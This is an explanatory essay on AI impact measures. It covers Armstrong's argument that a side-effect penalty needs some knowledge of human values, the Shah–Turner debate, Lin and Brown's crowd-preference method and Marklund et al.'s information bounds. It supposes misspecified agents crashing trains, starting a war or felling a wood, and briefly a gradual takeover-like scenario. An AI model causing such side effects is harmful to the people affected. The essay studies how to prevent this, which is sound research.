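A penalty is a hybrid if the designer fixes its form in advance and human feedback sets some of its numbers. Stuart Armstrong made the main case for hybrids in a short 2019 post, *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*. He argued that every impact measure needs some knowledge of what people value to work, but not a full account of their values.

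### A nuclear war that counts as low impact

Armstrong imagines a team of scientists announcing a low-impact AI with only four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, a red or a blue light. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the scientists can't remember which.

Anyone would say that the war has a high impact and the yellow light doesn't, but a utility function, which scores each way the world could go, can rank them the other way round. Armstrong describes one that depends only on whether a yellow light is on in that room during that hour, which makes starting the war the low-impact choice. The function is absurd, but an AI that had a low impact on every possible utility function would need to have a low impact on this one too.

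Suppose a designer scores each action by the average loss it causes over ten goals. One goal loses 100 points if the yellow light comes on. The other nine, such as running a hospital or growing wheat, each lose 100 points in a nuclear war. The war then scores 90 and the light scores 10. If the list has nine versions of the yellow-light goal and one hospital, the light scores 90 and the war 10. The formula is the same, so the result depends on which goals the designer lists. Taking the largest loss instead of the average doesn't help, because both actions then score 100.

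### Vases and convection currents

Armstrong's other example doesn't depend on strange goals. Strictly speaking, every action is irreversible, and a robot that crosses a room permanently alters the convection currents in the air. He asks why a penalty on irreversible change should apply to breaking the vases but not to altering the currents.

Suppose the robot describes a room by 100 facts, one about the vase and 99 about the movement of the air. The direct route breaks the vase and permanently changes 60 of the facts about the air, for 61 changes in total. The detour spares the vase but takes longer and permanently changes 70 of the facts about the air. A robot that minimizes the number of irreversible changes will therefore break the vase. This doesn't happen in the usual gridworld tests because they don't model air. Armstrong warns that a model's assumptions often hide a decision about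 what matters, and that problems appear when those assumptions fail.

The inaction baseline, which is the course of events without the agent, can also contain information about what people want. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives three reasons: people have already improved their surroundings, they will probably go on doing so, and they evolved to want conditions found on Earth, such as oxygen in the air. RLSP could not infer the desire for oxygen, but a penalty for departing from the baseline can still protect the oxygen.

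A measure can therefore benefit from information about human values even without human feedback. This makes it harder to call the measure value-free, but also suggests that it may need little more information from people.

### Goals and the ability to reach them

Rohin Shah, first author of "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World", raised a more realistic case in the discussion of Turner's 2018 list. He argued that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, would have been a catastrophe if people had valued human superiority at games very highly. The program and its moves would have been the same in that world, so a measure that ignores values has to treat the two cases the same way. It must either allow the catastrophe in that world or forbid a harmless program in ours.

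Turner replied that a low-impact agent could beat people at games while preserving their ability to beat it, for example by letting them switch it off. He thinks an impact measure should track people's ability to reach their goals, and that real catastrophes destroy that ability for many different goals. He raised the same objection to Armstrong's argument. In the example of the lights, the yellow light leaves nearly everyone as able to pursue their plans as before, while the war ends most of those plans.

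The reply doesn't work for a goal that one event can ruin forever. If people wanted never to lose a game to a machine, switching AlphaGo off after its first win would not help. The yellow-light function has the same form, because nothing can undo the fact that the light was on during that hour. Turner answered that human goals are not like this. Another participant suggested a possible exception, the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering. Turner doubted that people have such a goal. If they did, he argued, learning of one past instance would partly ruin the universe for them permanently. He thought people instead want as little suffering as possible.

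Turner's reply greatly weakens the yellow-light example, but it relies on an assumption about human values. The assumption is modest and probably true of most goals, and a designer could adopt it without asking anyone. But it is false for the bath water in Armstrong's bucket, because a bereaved person has no other way to keep that particular water.

The reply also allows some damage that people would mind. Shah asked whether a low-impact agent could break a vase if the owner could buy another. Turner said it could if breaking vases was its goal. Otherwise, he said, breaking the vase would still carry a small penalty, and the agent would go around it because it had no need to break it. This protects the vase only if the agent loses less reward by taking the detour than it would lose to the penalty.

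### What a capable system would find natural

Shah gave Armstrong a different reply, comparing his examples to "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method can succeed in every conceivable case. Shah pointed out that researchers who study programming languages face such theorems all the time and still get decent results in most cases they care about. A capable AI system would probably form concepts that match real divisions in the world, and would not treat an enormous loss from a yellow light as a reasonable goal.

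Armstrong agreed that the goal was unreasonable, but said his point was that somebody has to define a reasonable one, at least partly. Shah thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome without such a definition, though not enough confidence to put the risk of failure below one in a billion.

Natural concepts might rule out the yellow-light function, which picks out one room and one hour for no reason. They don't explain why convection currents matter less than vases, because convection is also a natural concept in physics. A robot needs information about people to know that householders care about vases and not convection currents. It might get that information from the designer's common sense or from ordinary text, as did the language model that decided whether to take the Lego car apart. The first half of Armstrong's argument therefore seems right, but it doesn't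 show that the information must come from feedback.

### Where people agree

The second half of the argument is that a little knowledge of values is enough, because people disagree greatly about morality but much less about what a low-impact agent should do. Armstrong's example is the advice "Don't needlessly smash the vases, but the convection currents are not important". He expects people of every political, moral and cultural persuasion to accept it. The same list of things to protect is therefore compatible with many sets of values, so it should be easier to specify than any one of them.

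Suppose eight moral outlooks all lead to the same list. Identifying a person's outlook would take three yes-or-no questions, which a designer who only wants the list can skip. Specifying the list therefore takes less information than specifying the whole outlook, but it may still take a lot. Armstrong himself suspected that deciding what matters was much harder than the rest of the problem.

The commenter Vika set a similar standard in her reply about the bucket. She wrote that an impact measure should require less input about human preferences than value learning in general. But this standard is easy to meet, since a measure that took 900,000 lines would pass if a full account of human values took a million.

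In some cases, people agree about what matters and differ only over how much it matters. Two householders may both object to needless damage to a vase, but one would accept a detour of 4 steps to avoid it and the other a detour of 40. A few answers from each would then be enough to set the penalty.

Felling a wood is more contentious. A forester may see a crop that will grow back, while a neighbour sees a place that nobody can replace. They disagree about whether the change is reversible, and so about how a side-effect measure should count it. But both would probably say that a robot sent to clear a footpath should not fell the wood. They only need to agree that felling it is a large change that the job doesn't require, even if they disagree about whether it would be bad.

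Agreement about which changes are large may not help when the disputed change is part of the task. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut costs, and the agent considers closing a polluting plant. The workers would lose their jobs, and the neighbours would get cleaner air. Everyone may agree that closing the plant is a large change, but keeping it open also harms the neighbours. An inaction baseline counts the lost jobs as impact but not the continuing pollution, and the neighbours could reasonably object that this favours the workers.

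Armstrong mentions an extreme version of this objection. Under a utility function that weights the present much more than the future, any delay could be intolerable. By that standard, an AI that holds back instead of improving the world immediately is responsible for the people who die in the meantime.

People also disagree about which beings count. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents built on language models will give up resources to avoid killing animals. The task includes a being with moral standing "that never speaks" and whose interests conflict with the agent's stated goals. Some people would call killing it a serious side effect, and others would give it hardly any weight. A designer who asks both groups and averages their answers will get a penalty that neither group accepts.

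One response is to negotiate an agreement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that everyone with a stake has negotiated and accepted. The forester and the neighbour might agree on a replanting rule without agreeing on what the wood is worth. An agent could then follow the rule, but it could not have learned the rule from their separate answers before they agreed.

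### Learning what a crowd has in common

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, present a way to use what people share without first separating it from what they don't. They assume that each user judges behaviour by a reward with two parts:

user's reward = personal part + shared part

The shared part is a large penalty, K, for every unsafe action and zero otherwise. The personal part varies by user, so one might want a robot to run fast while another wants it to stand still. The algorithm receives comparisons between pairs of runs, grouped by user, but no information about what each user wanted or which comparisons depended on safety.

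The obvious approach is to fit one reward to everybody's comparisons and combine it with the reward for a new task. Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited data and a large enough penalty K for a violation, the fitted reward ranks every safe run above every unsafe one. Suppose each run has ten steps and personal taste can add or subtract at most 1 point per step. Taste can then make two runs differ by at most 20 points, so a K above 20 ensures that nobody's taste outweighs a violation.

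The fitted reward also reflects people's personal tastes, especially those of whoever supplies the most data. With ten possible runs to rank, users of one kind who supply more than 90 per cent of the comparisons always determine the whole ranking, and a smaller share may be enough. The agent would then pursue those users' goal as well as its own task.

Lin and Brown therefore combine ways of behaving instead of rewards:

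1. A neural network examines a batch of comparisons from one user and assigns it a code that represents the user's taste.
2. For each code, the algorithm learns a skill, which is a way of behaving that a user with that taste would prefer.
3. When the agent gets a new task, a second network chooses a skill at every step, aiming only to earn as much task reward as possible.

If every user rejects unsafe actions, every skill should avoid them, and so should any combination of skills. Like CoCoRL, the method restricts the agent to acceptable behaviour without calculating a penalty for each kind of damage.

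The researchers tested two versions of their method, which learn the skills in different ways, in six simulated tasks, such as running within a speed limit. The table shows averages on a scale where the agent that knows the true safety penalty earns a task reward of 1, and the agent that ignores safety has a violation score of 1.

| Agent | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.46 | 1.00 |
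| Knows the true safety penalty | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Learns a penalty from comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Combines one crowd reward with the task reward, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combines skills, first version | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Combines skills, second version | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The skills kept most of the task reward and prevented nearly all violations. Combining rewards worked less well and depended heavily on the weight. Its violation score, averaged over the weights Lin and Brown tried, was 0.35 when every kind of user supplied the same amount of data and 0.45 when one kind supplied ten times as much as the others. The skills' violation scores were at most 0.04 in both cases.

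The agent that learned from comparisons about safety alone did about as well as the one given the true penalty. A designer who can ask people separately about safety may therefore not need the more complicated method.

A small language test used a single request, to talk about a pet, and two simulated users. An agent that followed only the task reward chose a harmful answer 24 per cent of the time. The agent with the new method never chose a harmful answer, but its task score was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the first agent.

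These results do not support Armstrong's premise that people agree, because the researchers built the agreement into the data. A program labelled every comparison using a reward that already contained the shared penalty. Lin and Brown acknowledge that real people may not share a standard of safety, and that a larger crowd is more likely to include someone whose standard differs. When Lin and Brown reversed some of the labels at random, the agents became less safe.

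Users may agree on what is harmful but tolerate different amounts of it. They then all object only when the harm exceeds the most permissive user's limit. If three villagers would accept the loss of 0, 5 and 50 trees respectively, all three object only when the agent fells more than 50. An agent that follows this consensus could fell 50 trees despite the other two villagers' objections.

Even that limit can fail if the agent changes skills too often. Suppose one skill cuts down 50 trees in the morning and none in the afternoon, and another cuts down none in the morning and 50 in the afternoon. Each stays within the limit, but an agent that switches from the first to the second at midday cuts down 100. Making the agent keep the same skill for longer reduces the problem, but leaves it less able to adapt to a new task.

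### Objective, safe and useful

The disagreements over AlphaGo and the yellow light are part of a wider dispute about what an impact measure can achieve. In 2019 Shah wrote that a measure can hardly have all three of the following properties:

- It is objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values.
- It is safe, meaning that it prevents every catastrophe.
- It is useful, meaning that the agent can still do worthwhile work.

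Shah had already shown that it is easy to have only the first two. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point, and doing nothing earns 0. If the designer subtracts 2 points for anything except doing nothing, the agent will never act, whatever people value. If the designer subtracts only half a point, the agent can do useful work, but also harmful work. To prevent only the harmful work, the measure has to distinguish it from useful work, and Shah doubted that it could do so without information about values.

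Turner thought the critics should first describe a terrible outcome with a low objective impact, and said he had yet to see one. He also said nobody had named a goal that an agent using attainable utility preservation could not pursue in some low-impact way. Another participant described a gradual disaster in which increasingly powerful AI changes the world so fast that people can no longer keep track of it or steer it. An agent that helps people cope with such a world might have as much impact as the agents causing the trouble. Turner thought limiting each agent's impact would help slow the change. Small simulated worlds cannot settle this dispute, because the harm comes from many systems acting on a whole society.

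Turner later suggested, with what he called low confidence, a different set of three properties from which a designer might have to choose two: large effects, no ready-made set of concepts for describing the world, and few or no assumptions about values. Attainable utility preservation could achieve small good effects without the designer supplying either concepts or values. He thought an agent that produced large benefits might avoid catastrophe without many assumptions about preferences, but it would need the right concepts. If so, a list of what exists and matters may be more important than exact penalties for losing each thing.

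Learning from people gives up objectivity, and the experiments only partly support the hope that it makes an agent more useful in return. RLSP did better than relative reachability in the battery test, but it let the robot break the vase that Alice never walked past, so it also gave up some safety. In Anand and Saisubramanian's vase task, the agent with the learned penalty was slower than one that knew the true penalties. Lin and Brown found that their agents were fairly useful and fairly safe, but didn't compare them with an agent that used a value-agnostic measure.

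Feedback makes an agent more useful mainly by lowering penalties that were too high, so setting a minimum penalty that feedback can't lower trades some usefulness for safety.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a result that seems to count against the claim that a little knowledge is enough. They consider a very capable agent that knows how its environment works and pursues a reward fixed in advance. The reward depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

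They call the agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold. The threshold is higher than the value of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal, but no higher than the value of acting without any information. A robot acting at random will probably fall over and lie on the floor, while a very capable one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. To keep the agent above the threshold, the reward must contain at least this much information about what the designer wants:

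information needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × gap

Attainability is the chance that the agent can bring about a given outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might be in. The formula uses the highest attainability of any outcome. The gap is a Kullback-Leibler divergence that grows as the threshold rises further above what an arbitrary goal would achieve.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the figure for an arbitrary goal, including an allowance for its variability, is 0.01. The gap is then about 2.3 bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If even the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits. The reward has to identify many good outcomes because most of them will be impossible in the agent's actual environment.

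The calculation assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. If an owner protects one vase, the agent learns nothing about the vase next to it. Learned penalties, however, depend on similarities between outcomes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which groups of outcomes have the same value. They still expect the requirement to be enormous, because they think similar outcomes are likely to be possible or impossible together.

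That seems doubtful for a broad group such as "nothing valuable is broken". Suppose the group contains ten million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is then more than 99.99 per cent, and the minimum falls to about 2.3 bits. This is only a lower bound, so the designer may need much more, but the theorem no longer rules out needing only a little.

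Many impact penalties also fall outside the theorem, which requires the reward to be independent of how the environment works once the designer's preferences are known. A penalty measured against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing depends directly on the environment, and so does relative reachability. Shah's 2-point penalty for doing anything isn't covered either, because it applies to actions rather than outcomes. It keeps the agent idle without using any information about preferences. The theorem applies most directly to a learned penalty that scores outcomes and that nobody updates after deployment.

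Another theorem in the same paper is more favourable to hybrids. It concerns an agent that maximizes a reward minus a penalty for departing from a default way of behaving. Given any information about preferences, however little, there is a reward that lets this agent do better than the default, as long as the penalty is strong enough and some default behaviours turn out better than others. The penalty requires no information from people about the task. But the theorem doesn't show how large the improvement is, or how a designer can find the right strength for the penalty. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent ask questions as it works, so that the designer doesn't have to specify everything in advance.

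How much an agent knows about human values matters less than which mistakes remain. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes two trains approaching a junction where an agent controls two switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, and turning only one at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on the train. If both turn, they crash, which people value at 0. An agent that has learned the first three values exactly, but values the crash at 1, will crash the trains. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so an agent could value more than 99.9 per cent of them correctly and still choose a disaster.

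A learned penalty with the same gap would be less dangerous, because it would fail to penalize the crash but wouldn't reward it. If the task reward is for running trains on time, the agent would still send both trains straight, because turning slows them down. The missing penalty leads to a crash only if the task reward favours the crash.

How much a penalty must cover also depends on whether the designer wants to prevent all unwelcome damage or only catastrophes. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues class a broken vase as harmful but not catastrophic. They measure a loss as a share of the difference between the world's value without the agent and the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. If those values are 100 and 0, breaking a vase that lowers the world's value to 99.99 loses 0.01 per cent of the difference. A penalty that guards only against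 catastrophes can therefore misjudge a great many small losses of this kind. But both reference values depend on the designer's true preferences, so somebody still has to know which losses are large.
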